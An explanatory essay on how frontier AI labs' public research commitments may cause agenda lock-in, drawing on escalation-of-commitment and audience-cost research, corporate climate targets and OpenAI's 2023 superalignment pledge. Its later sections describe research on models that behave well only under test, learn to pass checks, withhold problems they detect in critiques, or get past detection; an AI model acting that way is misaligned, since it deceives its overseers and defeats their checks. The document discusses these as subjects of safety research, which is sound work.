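# Public research commitments by frontier AI labs and agenda lock-in

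## What a public research commitment is, and what would count as lock-in

A public research commitment is a published statement by an AI company that it will spend certain resources on a research problem, reach a result by a date, or meet a research condition before it acts. The leading companies have made several such commitments about safety since 2023. That year, OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing capacity it had then secured to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In 2025, Anthropic set a goal for understanding the inner workings of its models by 2027. A lab that has publicly committed to a line of research may find it hard to stop, even after the evidence no longer supports the work. Such commitments may also have very little effect on what a lab does.

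Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their choice of research matters partly because outsiders cannot easily do the same work. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives three reasons: some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, some safety methods work only on large models, and much of the research needs deeper access to a model than a paying customer gets.

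Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, including when they cannot check its work. Most of the difficulty comes from work they cannot check, which Anthropic compares to a chess novice trying to spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. A model consists of a vast quantity of numbers adjusted during training, and no programmer decided what each one is for. Researchers try to work backwards from these numbers to steps that people can follow. They hope, among other things, to distinguish a well-behaved model from one that behaves well only during tests, since the two may look the same from outside.

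Compute is the processing capacity that labs use to train, run and study models. The same chips can serve customers, train the next model or run safety experiments, so a lab that promises compute for one use is agreeing to have less for the others.

A research agenda is a line of research with its own problem, methods and staff. Anthropic listed six in 2023, including interpretability, "scalable oversight" (using AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems) and training small models to misbehave so that researchers can study the failure. Agendas draw on the same limited pool of people and compute. Agenda lock-in occurs when a lab keeps working on one agenda longer than the evidence warrants because changing course has become difficult.

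### Four kinds of commitment

A lab can pledge resources to a research problem without committing to a method. For example, in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI pledged to use "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to work on aligning systems much more capable than people.

A lab can instead promise a result by a date, as Anthropic did with its 2027 goal for interpretability. OpenAI also did this in its post, where it aimed to solve the core technical problems within the same four years. Anthropic's goal carries more risk of lock-in because it names a method, while OpenAI's names only a problem. OpenAI also wrote that it expected its research priorities to "evolve substantially". If one technique disappoints, a lab in OpenAI's position can try another and still keep its promise, whereas a lab that has promised results from interpretability in particular has less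 room to switch.

Conditions work differently because the lab must meet them before it can do something it wants. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, began in September 2023 as what Anthropic (2026) calls if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain level of capability, such as biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, the company was to introduce stricter safeguards.

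The mildest kind of commitment is a promise to publish or report. When Anthropic rewrote the RSP in February 2026, it promised to publish Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models, every three to six months. A promise to report doesn't specify what to research, so it influences agendas indirectly, by letting outsiders see what happened to the other promises.

### How an announcement could hold an agenda in place

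A public commitment can most obviously lock a lab in through the threat of embarrassment. Once a lab announces a goal, journalists, rivals, job candidates and its own staff expect the result, and they can notice and write about it if the work stops. Labs care about their record of keeping commitments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that his company had a good history of "sticking to our commitments", in contrast to some competitors. An executive who has said that has more to lose from a reversal. Anthropic presented its 2026 rewrite of the RSP as a reasoned revision, but Semafor reported that the company had "dropped its pledge" to pause development if its models' capabilities far outran safety research. The prospect of such coverage did not prevent the change.

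Announcements also attract researchers. OpenAI's 2023 post was largely a job advertisement, and it urged machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment to switch to it. Researchers who join for the announced work have skills that suit it and a personal reason to want it continued. If the lab drops the work, it must find them something else to do or lose them.

Outsiders cannot easily see how much a lab's public positions affect its hiring, but one first-hand account exists. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many came because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. Whenever such a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic "because of X". He reports that once a few candidates have said so, those companies almost always become much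 more interested in X.

Amodei offers this as an explanation of how good practice spreads through the industry. Though he does not draw the inference himself, it also suggests how lock-in could occur. If X is a research programme, a lab that drops it may also lose the people who came for it. Rivals may have adopted X to compete for recruits, without asking whether the research was working, and one lab's announcement could then help keep several labs on the same agenda. The account supports this only weakly, because Amodei gives no figures and is describing a success of his own company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that candidates who want a job at Anthropic may cite X because they need to show that they fit its culture, which would give the rival a false idea of how much X matters to recruits.

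Coordination also makes commitments hard to change. OpenAI expected "many teams to contribute" to its superalignment effort, from inventing methods to using them in products. Anthropic hoped that the RSP would be an "internal forcing function", a goal that makes many teams prioritize work they would otherwise put off. The company credits the policy with better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. But once research, security and product teams have arranged their schedules around a goal, a team that changes its mind has to negotiate with all the others.

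Leaders can also become attached to their own choices. OpenAI announced that Ilya Sutskever, its cofounder and chief scientist, had made superalignment his "core research focus" and would lead the team jointly with Jan Leike. When a senior person's name is on an agenda, a judgment against the agenda is partly a judgment against that person. For decades, psychologists have run experiments on escalation of commitment, the tendency of people to put more into a failing course of action because they chose it. Anthropic tried to disclaim any such attachment in 2023, when it described its research plans as short-term bets to which it had "little attachment", though a statement like that is easier to write than to act on three years later.

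### A simple model

A small model helps to separate these costs. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its quantities for a real lab. In the model, a lab works on one agenda and could move the same people and compute to another.

- G is the gain from moving, as the lab values it.
- S is the ordinary switching cost: retraining, new tools, half-finished work. A lab pays it whether or not it ever announced anything.
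- R is the reputational cost, which is what the lab loses in trust, recruits, staff morale or political standing by visibly dropping the announced agenda.

The lab changes agenda only if G > S + R. If it had announced nothing, R would be zero and it would change agenda whenever G > S. The announcement therefore affects the decision only when S < G < S + R, and that range is the lock-in it causes.

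Let S = 4 and R = 8. A lab that never made an announcement switches agendas for any gain above 4. A lab that did make one switches only for a gain above 12, so it forgoes gains between 4 and 12. If the other agenda is better by 7, the lab that made the announcement stays, and its research ends up 3 worse off (7 − 4) than if it had switched. If the other agenda is better by 3, the lab is right to stay, because the gain is smaller than S. If the other agenda is better by 15, the lab switches and accepts the damage to its reputation.

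The reasoning in this example is sound, because R is a real loss to the lab and a sensible manager counts it. Escalation of commitment, by contrast, is an error that distorts the estimate of G. Suppose the true gain is 13, enough to justify a move even after counting all of R, but the executive who chose the present agenda puts it at 10. The lab then stays because the executive has underestimated G.

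Recruitment and coordination complicate the sum because they raise S as well as R. If hiring for the announced work raises S from 4 to 6, the lab needs a gain above 14 before it switches, and the announcement accounts for the entire increase from 4 to 14. Someone who studied the lab afterwards and treated 6 as the ordinary switching cost would understate the announcement's effect.

The barrier also stops changes that would be bad for safety. Suppose the lab's leaders place a value of 10 on moving its safety researchers to a product. They would move them if the lab had made no announcement, but not with R at 8.

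### Lock-in and justified persistence

Research often continues through disappointing results for good reasons, and in the model these are the cases where G is smaller than S. Ordinary switching costs in science can be high. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used US National Institutes of Health data to estimate how scientists respond to funding for particular topics, and found that moving a scientist even to a slightly different topic takes a substantial amount of money. A lab that stays on its agenda may be facing the same costs, whether or not it has made a public promise. But S may well be lower inside a lab, because a company can reassign its employees in a way that a funding agency cannot reassign university scientists.

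Lock-in is also harder to identify in long-odds research. Anthropic called its interpretability work "a big, risky bet" in 2023 and said it would change direction if it saw evidence that other work was more promising. Anyone who knowingly makes such a bet should expect some bad years, so slow progress is weak evidence against the agenda. The agenda is better judged by whether some other use of the same people has come to look more promising.

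To show lock-in, one would need evidence that another agenda was better by enough to justify switching, and that the lab stayed because of its announcement rather than because its researchers honestly disagreed about the evidence. The evidence for switching must have been available at the time, because an agenda that had failed by 2026 may still have been the best choice in 2024. The lab's motive is harder to establish, but internal documents and the accounts of former staff can help. So can a comparison with a lab that pursued the same agenda without publicly committing to it. If both labs kept at it equally long, the commitment probably made little difference.

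### Outcomes to look for

The history of a commitment will usually fit one of five descriptions.

- *Kept.* The lab did what it had promised. In April 2026 Anthropic recorded that it had completed one of its published safety goals, an internal report on how new data retention policies could improve its safeguards.
- *Openly revised.* The lab changed the goal and published the change. The same record shows that Anthropic, having launched a set of ambitious "moonshot" research projects, replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.
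- *Silently dropped.* The work stops and the lab publishes nothing. Outsiders find out from departures, or when the date passes without comment.
- *Never resourced.* The promise stands on paper but the people or compute do not arrive. Fortune (2024) reported this of OpenAI's superalignment team, on the word of half a dozen people familiar with its work.
- *Declared met on generous terms.* The lab announces success on an easier reading than its audience had in mind. Wording decides how much room there is for this. A lab can meet a goal to "launch" projects by starting them. OpenAI set itself a harder test in 2023, when it wrote that solving superalignment would include convincing the machine learning and safety community that it had done so.

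Real cases fall between these descriptions. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores 16 companies on promises they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The six highest scorers, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, average 74.4%, a score that means a company has only partly kept its promises.

None of the five outcomes shows by itself whether a lab was locked in. A lab may keep a promise because the research was going well, or because it felt unable to stop. Openly revising a goal is evidence against lock-in if the lab does it promptly, but a lab that revises its goal two years after the evidence turned against it was locked in for those two years. A pledge that never received its resources is close to the opposite of lock-in, since there was little work for the lab to be locked into.

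### Three views of what announcements do

Some people think announcements bind labs too tightly, because labs have to write their commitments before they know what the research will find, and are penalised as much for an honest change of mind as for a broken promise. Strict conditions may also distort the evidence. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists this among Anthropic's reasons for rewriting the policy in 2026. Under the old policy, reaching a higher capability threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached one. Anthropic wanted to drop the requirement, which is a reason to treat its argument with caution, but the incentive does follow from how the rule worked.

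Others think announcements bind too little. A lab writes and interprets its own promises, judges whether it has kept them, and can amend them. Fortune's report suggests that a lab can fail to keep even a numerical pledge of compute. On this view, R is small compared with the commercial pressures on a frontier lab. If the leaders in the example valued the move to a product at 20 instead of 10, an R of 8 would not stop them. The main danger would then be that labs end safety agendas too early. Both camps could be right about different commitments, since R may be large for a threshold that would halt the training of new models but close to zero for a pledged share of compute that outsiders cannot audit.

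A third group holds that public goals are useful inside a company if it can revise them. Anthropic took this position in 2026 with its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of "nonbinding but publicly-declared" safety goals. It promises to grade its own progress on them. In the model, R would then depend on how the lab leaves an agenda. Suppose R is 1 if the lab publishes a revision with reasons and 8 if it is caught dropping the work quietly. With S at 4, a lab would openly make a change worth 7, while a lab that tried to make the change unnoticed would still risk the full penalty. However, a lab with a purely commercial motive can also publish a revision with a respectable reason and face an R of only 1. The arrangement's success therefore depends on how well employees and outside readers can tell a good reason from a pretext, and most of the evidence they would need is inside the lab.

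## Research on why public promises persist, and how often they are dropped

Most of the evidence for lock-in comes from outside AI, in psychologists' experiments on escalation of commitment and political scientists' work on why leaders struggle to retreat from public threats. Both suggest that a promise can keep someone on a course that no longer makes sense. However, studies of companies' public targets suggest that firms drop many of them and that hardly anyone notices.

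### Escalation of commitment

In 1976, Barry Staw ran the best-known experiment on escalation. He asked 240 business students to play a financial executive at a company with falling profits. Half of them first chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research and development, and learned how that division had performed over the next five years. They then split another $20 million between the two divisions. The other half made only the second decision, after reading that a different executive had made the first. In each half, some students read that the chosen division had done well and others that it had done badly.

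On average, students who had picked a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million of the $20 million. The other three groups each averaged between $8 million and $9.5 million, a little under an even split. Students who had inherited a failing choice from someone else did not favour it, so the extra money depended on both the bad result and the student's responsibility for the choice. Staw explained this as self-justification, because the first decision would look right if the new money turned the division around.

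Other researchers have had trouble reproducing this. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, found no escalation when they repeated the condition in which Staw had seen it. Some of their participants cut the failing division's money, and others split the funds about equally. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found that their 365 participants invested more in the more promising project. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a catalogue entry on replications of Staw's paper, also lists a 2022 study with mixed results. The most recent attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support. Its plans were registered in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

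It would therefore be unwise to assume that a lab's executives automatically escalate their commitment to a failing project. The experiments also differed greatly from work at an AI lab, since Staw's students had known about their chosen division for only a few minutes and were spending imaginary money. The effect could be stronger in real organisations, because a research director who has spent three years building a team has much more to justify. It could also be weaker, because a director has colleagues who argue back.

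Dunegan, Barton and Duchon's *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* found conditional support, in a working organisation, for the advice that the person who made the first decision should not make the later ones. A lab that followed this advice would let someone other than the executive who announced a research goal decide whether to continue it. Another common remedy is to make decision-makers answer to others for their choices. FORRT lists a failed 2021 attempt to replicate the finding that this reduces escalation. The researchers followed the original materials closely and then tried a stronger version, but neither reproduced the effect.

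Other people's opinions, like the desire for self-justification, can lead people to keep investing. In a doctoral dissertation, Umphres (2020) describes four experiments and a replication, with a total of 2,754 American adults, on how observers judge people who keep investing. Observers rated decision-makers who put in more after an earlier investment as more competent, warm and confident than those who stopped. When there had been no earlier investment, observers preferred those who held back. A manager who expects the next round of funding to be wasted may therefore still improve their reputation by approving it.

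### Audience costs

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, models a similar penalty for national leaders. In his model of a crisis, each leader decides at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down loses whatever the dispute was about and also incurs an "audience cost", the penalty his own public imposes for retreating after he took a public stand. The audience cost corresponds to R in the earlier model, except that it grows as the confrontation goes on. If the same is true of labs, a research goal that executives repeat in interviews and job advertisements will be harder to drop in its third year than in its first.

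In Fearon's theory, audience costs help a leader make credible threats. A leader who was bluffing would be reluctant to risk them, so an adversary can infer that a leader who threatens publicly probably means it. But audience costs can also lead him into a war he would not have fought over the original stakes, because his threats have made backing down too damaging. If this happens to both sides, they can end up in a war that neither wanted at the start.

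*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) used survey experiments to provide the first direct evidence of audience costs, the public disapproval leaders face when they make a threat and then back down. People disapproved more of a leader who threatened force and then backed down than of one who stayed out of the crisis. This held under a wide range of conditions, and the disapproval grew with the level of escalation.

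Trager (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, pointed out that Tomz had not compared the penalty with the political cost of going to war, so the penalty might be too small to matter. Trager's survey experiments suggest that it can be large enough for a president to prefer a war that the country will not win.

For a threat to work, the other side must also believe that the leader would lose support for backing down. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, tested this on 1,404 Americans in October 2025. Participants read about an imaginary country that wanted the United States to give up a military base next door. Its leader either threatened to remove the base by force or made no threat, and in both versions he then did nothing. Expected approval of the leader among his own people was 28.6 percentage points lower after the empty threat.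 The drop was about the same for a dictatorship (30.0 points) as for a democracy (27.1). Outsiders evidently expect leaders to lose support over broken threats even where voters cannot remove them. This mildly supports the idea that rivals and governments take a lab's promises seriously, since voters cannot remove a lab's chief executive either.

The main objection is that leaders know a clear threat would bind them and so avoid making one. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, reviewed crises since 1945 and found hardly any in which audience costs played a significant part. Leaders nearly always kept their threats vague about what they would do, when, and in response to what. They could then argue that the opponent's action was not the kind they had warned about, that a concession elsewhere had made a response unnecessary, or that some minor gesture counted as carrying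 out the threat. When leaders did issue a clear ultimatum, they had almost always already decided to fight.

A lab can get out of a promise in most of these ways, for example by declaring a goal met by a lenient standard. If labs make firm promises only about work they were going to do anyway, keeping those promises is little evidence that announcing them constrained the labs.

Snyder and Borghard also found that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches what the leader said. They found no case in which a public that opposed the use of force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. This suggests that the damage to a lab's reputation from dropping an agenda depends on what its audience thinks of the agenda. If staff, recruits and outside researchers agree that a method has failed, few of them will blame the lab for dropping it. The damage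 is high when the lab has learned something that its audience doesn't yet know or accept. Lock-in of this kind is therefore most likely when the negative results are unpublished or in dispute.

Audience costs are hard to measure from the historical record. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, 2018) explains why many researchers had thought it impossible. If leaders expected a large penalty for backing down, they would never back down, and nobody would observe the penalty. Some political scientists call audience costs "dark matter" for this reason. The same difficulty applies to AI companies, because a lab that fears embarrassment may keep its promise or never make one, and outsiders would see no penalty in either case.

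Most of these studies deal with threats to act, but some of the labs' promises are to hold back, such as not training or releasing a model until a research condition is met. Levy and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, argue that a public that values consistency should punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then enters it, just as it punishes one who makes a threat and then backs down. If they are right, audience costs should also apply to a lab that goes ahead after promising to wait.

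### What happened to companies' climate targets

Climate targets offer a larger sample of public promises by companies. As with research commitments, companies set them voluntarily, several years ahead, and report on their own progress. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 firms with emissions targets that ended in 2020. Their data came from CDP, which collects climate disclosures from companies. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of either a firm's direct emissions or the emissions from the energy it buys.

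Of these firms, 633 (61%) met their targets and 88 (8%) missed at least one. The remaining 320 (31%) had targets that disappeared, meaning that the firm had not met the target and stopped reporting on it before the final results were due. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finnair, Finland's national airline. In 2020, Finnair's financial statements did not mention its target for that year, and the company had set new ones for 2025 and 2045.

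Some targets disappeared because the firm had replaced them with more ambitious ones, and as a group the firms whose targets disappeared did not cut emissions significantly less than those that met theirs. But where the missing target was for total emissions, the researchers could use the firm's disclosures to work out whether it would have met the target, and 63% of those firms would have failed. The pandemic explains little, since only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020.

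Journalists covered only three of the 88 firms that missed a target, and all three had admitted it in their sustainability reports. The researchers found no coverage of the 320 disappearances. Firms had little reason to volunteer the information, and only 26 of the 78 sustainability reports from failed firms acknowledged the miss. Twelve firms issued press releases about the outcome of their targets, and all twelve had met them.

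Jiang and colleagues then tested whether companies were penalized for missing their targets. They found no significant effect on share prices, trading volumes, media sentiment, the number of environmental proposals from shareholders, or the environmental performance scores that rating agencies give companies. Announcing a target, however, had improved both media sentiment and environmental scores. The lack of a penalty was not explained by investors having already reacted to earlier progress reports, or by their forgiving firms for aiming high or for the disruption of the pandemic. A company could therefore benefit from announcing a target without being penalized for missing it, and large firms still routinely make such promises. *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026) reports that 84% of companies in the S&P 500 disclosed a climate target in 2025.

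Headlines mentioned the failure at two of the three firms that attracted coverage, FedEx and Kraft Heinz. Their shares fell about 4% and 6%, respectively, relative to expectations in the period around the articles, and both faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases are weak evidence, and other news may have moved the shares. Still, journalists found these stories because the companies had admitted the failures, so any penalty fell on firms that were honest.

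This is a problem for the view that labs should set public goals and revise them openly. If being caught silently dropping a goal harms a lab eight times as much as revising it openly, as in the earlier example, silence still harms the lab less on average unless outsiders notice more than one case in eight. Outsiders noticed a far smaller share of dropped emissions targets.

Attention seems to make a difference. Firms that received more coverage on greenhouse gas issues met their targets more often and let fewer disappear, and targets disappeared less often in countries with a freer press. But disappearances were more common in countries that require environmental disclosure. Jiang and colleagues suggest that pressure to succeed may make it less damaging for a firm to let a target disappear than to miss it, though they cannot rule out that firms in other countries report their successes less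 reliably.

### AI companies' promises to the White House

The 16 companies studied in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* had all made essentially the same eight commitments, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and researching their risks to society. The commitments came with no penalties and no system for checking compliance.

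The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 pass-or-fail indicators. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on about 76% of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports, so a company that had done the work but published nothing about it failed. But the scoring was lenient in one respect, because a company could earn a point for one constructive step even if its other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, received a pass for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

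The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. Scores by topic varied at least as much:

| Commitment | Average of 16 companies | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 71% | 100% | 86% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 75% | 50% | 100% |
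| Sharing information on risks | 53% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Testing models for dangerous behaviour | 35% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 67% | 0% | 67% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Protecting model weights from theft | 23% | 67% | 67% | 33% |

The top score in the table is high partly because half of the companies made no audio or image models and passed automatically. The bottom score, for weight security (protecting the numbers that make a model work), is uncertain. The paper gives the average as 17% in some places and 23% in others, depending on whether Palantir is counted as scoring zero or full marks.

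Two of the indicators come close to a research commitment. One was whether the company advances AI safety research, a promise general enough to be easy to keep, and 12 of the 16 companies passed, including Apple. The other was whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams. To pass, a company had to identify such a team and publish evidence that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks. Only Google and Inflection did so, and OpenAI, the top scorer overall, failed.

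The scores are weak evidence of whether the promises changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Both groups signed more than 15 months before the scoring, so the researchers suspect that the early signatories' existing practices fitted the commitments better. Snyder and Borghard found a similar pattern with ultimatums, which leaders tended to issue when they already meant to act. The scoring paper recommends that companies report what they did differently because of a commitment, since this information is needed to tell a binding promise from a description of current practice.

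### Applying this to research goals

A company has a good deal of control over its emissions and can usually measure them, but a lab can give a research problem all the people and compute it promised and still fail because the problem was harder than anyone knew. A missed research goal is therefore weaker evidence of bad faith than a missed emissions target, and the audience has more reason to forgive it. However, a lab that never really tried can also blame the difficulty of the problem. To tell the two apart, an outsider would have to look at how many people worked on the problem and how much compute they had, rather than at the results.

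Outsiders can rarely tell why AI labs keep their public research commitments or how often they drop them. Firms that report to CDP regularly fill in a survey on their progress, which allowed Jiang and colleagues to tell when a target had disappeared. AI labs have no equivalent survey for research spending.

Frontier labs, however, attract much more scrutiny than the typical firm with a climate target. There are only a few, and journalists and safety researchers read their announcements closely. Their employees also know where the compute goes, and some talk to reporters, as happened with OpenAI's superalignment team. When a leading lab abandons a well-known goal, someone is probably more likely to notice than the near-total silence about emissions targets suggests, though that silence may be a fair guide to what happens to minor goals.

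Climate targets also tend to belong to a company as a whole, while a research goal may belong to one executive. In Staw's experiment, students who had inherited someone else's failing choice gave it no extra money. This suggests that the difference matters a great deal, although the replications weaken that evidence. If so, escalation should weaken when the executive leaves or hands over the decision. The lab should still risk its reputation by dropping the goal, because the promise was made in its name and the successor has to answer for it. A change of leadership is thus one of the few occasions when an outsider might be able to tell whether escalation or concern for reputation had been keeping an agenda going.

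## OpenAI's 2023 superalignment pledge and its research programme

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team to work on superalignment, its name for aligning AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI explained that developers aligned existing models by having people judge their output, but that people would be unable to judge the work of a system much smarter than themselves. It thought such systems could arrive that decade and admitted that it did not know how to control one.

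In its announcement, OpenAI called solving the core technical challenges within four years "an incredibly ambitious goal" and said it might fail. It pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to date without a similar warning. It planned to build an automated researcher roughly as capable as a human one and have it do most of the remaining work, but did not promise to keep to this method. Before 2027, outsiders could therefore check little except whether OpenAI was keeping its compute pledge.

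In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment and the team's co-leader with Sutskever, described the team's interim goals. He said that by mid-2025 the team should know which techniques would make an automated researcher trustworthy, so that most of the remaining work would be engineering. By mid-2026 it should have nearly finished building the researcher, leaving a year for the researcher to help align superintelligence.

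Filan also asked what would happen if the research had failed after the four years. Leike answered that OpenAI would have to tell the public, because "we are accountable to that goal", and might then look for more time or change its approach. He said that if AI models turned out to be too weak to do alignment research, the project would run late, but the problem would also be less urgent.

### What 20% of the compute meant

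In a 2023 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin put a sceptical listener's concern to Leike. OpenAI's compute was growing every year, the listener pointed out, so a fifth of what it had in July 2023 might soon look small. Leike replied that "secured" covered everything OpenAI could use at the time and everything it had ordered, which was a great deal. He added that the compute was for the alignment problem and "not necessarily for this particular team", and that another team might use much of it to scale up one of the methods.

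Many people thought OpenAI had promised more than it had. The South China Morning Post left out the words "to date", and the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, told its newsletter readers that the team had 20% of OpenAI's compute. Wiblin introduced the interview by saying that OpenAI would give the project over 20% of its compute.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a source who said nobody had told the superalignment team whether the promise meant 20% of computing power a year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of it in the fourth year.

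The amount of compute OpenAI pledged depends heavily on how the pledge is read. As an invented example, suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and its total compute then tripled every year. The pledge would be 20 units, or 5 a year if OpenAI spread it evenly over four years.

| Year | Total compute | Pledge, spread evenly | Pledge as share of total | A fifth of all compute |
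|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 5% | 20 |
| 2 | 300 | 5 | 1.7% | 60 |
| 3 | 900 | 5 | 0.6% | 180 |
| 4 | 2,700 | 5 | under 0.2% | 540 |
| All four | 4,000 | 20 | 0.5% | 800 |

A reader who took the pledge to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's compute would have expected 800 units, 40 times as much as the wording requires. If OpenAI had meant a fifth of its July 2023 compute every year, the total would have been 80 units, a tenth of what that reader expected.

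A pledge weighted towards the last year would have been almost impossible to enforce, because nobody could have shown before 2027 that OpenAI had broken it. OpenAI could have supplied 2 units in each of the first three years and still kept the pledge by supplying the other 14 in the fourth.

Growth on this scale would also have made the pledge easier to keep. In the fourth year, OpenAI could have supplied all 20 units at once with about 0.7% of that year's compute. A share that small would hardly have forced the company to neglect other research, but it also makes a failure to supply the compute harder to excuse. Kahn's sources said the team never got close to its 20%.

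Leike thought the compute budget should be compared with what OpenAI had previously devoted to alignment, rather than with what it devoted to more capable models, and said the increase was much more than threefold. He was confident that the team could make a strong case for more compute if it ran out and had a good plan for using it. His comparison is reasonable if the research needs a fixed amount of compute. But the team wanted to run experiments on the most capable models, and such experiments tend to need more compute as the models grow.

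### The automated alignment researcher

In 2023, labs aligned chatbots mainly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Leike expected RLHF to fail once models did work that people could not check. He did not think anyone knew what a full solution for superintelligence would look like, so he proposed an intermediate step. The team would align a system about as good at alignment research as the best human researchers, then run many copies of it to work on aligning superintelligence. The copies would first work out how to align a somewhat better successor, which would do the same for the next one.

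Leike expected the system to take over one kind of task after another, such as running an experiment or suggesting follow-ups to a paper. He wanted it to do 99% or even 99.9% of the work, because the share left to people limits how much research gets done. Researchers who do only one task in a hundred themselves can complete up to a hundred times as much research. Training the system on small, separate tasks might make it less capable than training it on whole projects, but OpenAI could accept that because it would not be selling the system in competition with other companies.

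The team planned to train the automated researcher with scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people evaluate the work of other AI systems. For example, if one model writes a program and a second points out a bug, a person only has to confirm that the bug is real, which is much easier than finding it. Leike also described a way to check whether the critic was reporting all the problems it could detect. Researchers plant a subtle flaw in a good piece of work, train one copy of a model to tell the flawed version from the original, and ask another copy to write a critique. In a hypothetical case where the trained copy spots the flaw 90% of the time but the critiques mention it only 60% of the time, the model can detect many problems that it does not report.

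Oversight would never cover everything, so the team also wanted to study generalization, meaning how training on tasks people can supervise affects a model's behaviour on tasks they cannot.

After training the automated researcher, the team would have to find out whether it was aligned or only appeared to be. The team planned to automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. It had to keep these checks out of training, since a model trained on them could learn to pass them without being aligned. For the search inside the model, OpenAI had already used GPT-4 to write explanations of what each neuron, or single unit, in the much smaller GPT-2 responds to. Leike admitted that the explanations were generally not very good. He hoped interpretability would help, but he called it "neither necessary, nor sufficient" and saw a good chance of solving alignment by studying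 behaviour alone.

Finally, the team would test these methods by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether they were caught. Leike wanted to give these models harmless aims, such as getting a person to say a catchphrase, so that any that escaped detection would do no damage. The tests would also show how close current models were to lying consistently. If researchers had to give a model a lot of help before it could get past the checks, the danger was probably still some way off.

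### Reactions in 2023

The size of the commitment impressed people who followed AI safety. Wiblin thought the project had a "frankly bizarre likelihood" of being among the most important things to happen that decade. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, wrote that the compute was far more than anyone had expected, though he noted that the pledge covered 20% of the compute secured to date, not 20% of future compute. Leike pointed out to Wiblin that nobody had forced OpenAI to promise anything, and took the pledge as a sign that the company was serious. But the pledge was good evidence of seriousness only if OpenAI expected that breaking it would hurt the company.

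Mowshowitz was much less impressed by the plan. He argued that a human-level automated researcher would itself be a general intelligence, which OpenAI would have to align before it could help. If each system then aligned its successor, he expected errors to build up along the way. He also argued that searching for bad behaviour and training it away would leave any bad behaviour the search could not find.

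He also worried that a machine able to do alignment research could do research on making AI more capable. When Filan raised a similar point, Leike answered that far more people work on capabilities than on alignment, so alignment would gain more if automation helped both groups equally. That assumes a lab would share its automated researchers evenly between the two, and it would have commercial reasons not to.

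Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, was less pessimistic about the plan in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces. He doubted that the oversight methods would keep working indefinitely without major new ideas, but he saw little sign that this would be a practical problem for systems only modestly better than people. His main complaint was that Leike had listed the encouraging results but not the discouraging ones.

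Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of the labs' safety plans, asked how the team would know if it was failing. Leike said it would measure progress on parts of its roadmap, see how well the alignment of GPT-5 went, and watch how fast AI was advancing. He did not say what result would count against the plan. Mowshowitz objected that a method might work on GPT-5 and fail on a superintelligence. His objection matters for lock-in because a team can change course in time only if it can recognise failure.

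Other critics thought OpenAI was attempting the wrong thing. In an opinion piece for The Information, the entrepreneur Liron Shapira argued that the company should pause instead.

The deadline caused less disagreement than one might expect. Mowshowitz thought an ambitious public deadline could be useful even if OpenAI missed it, because it might push the company to solve in six years a problem that would otherwise have taken seven. But he wanted OpenAI to say what it would do if the effort failed.

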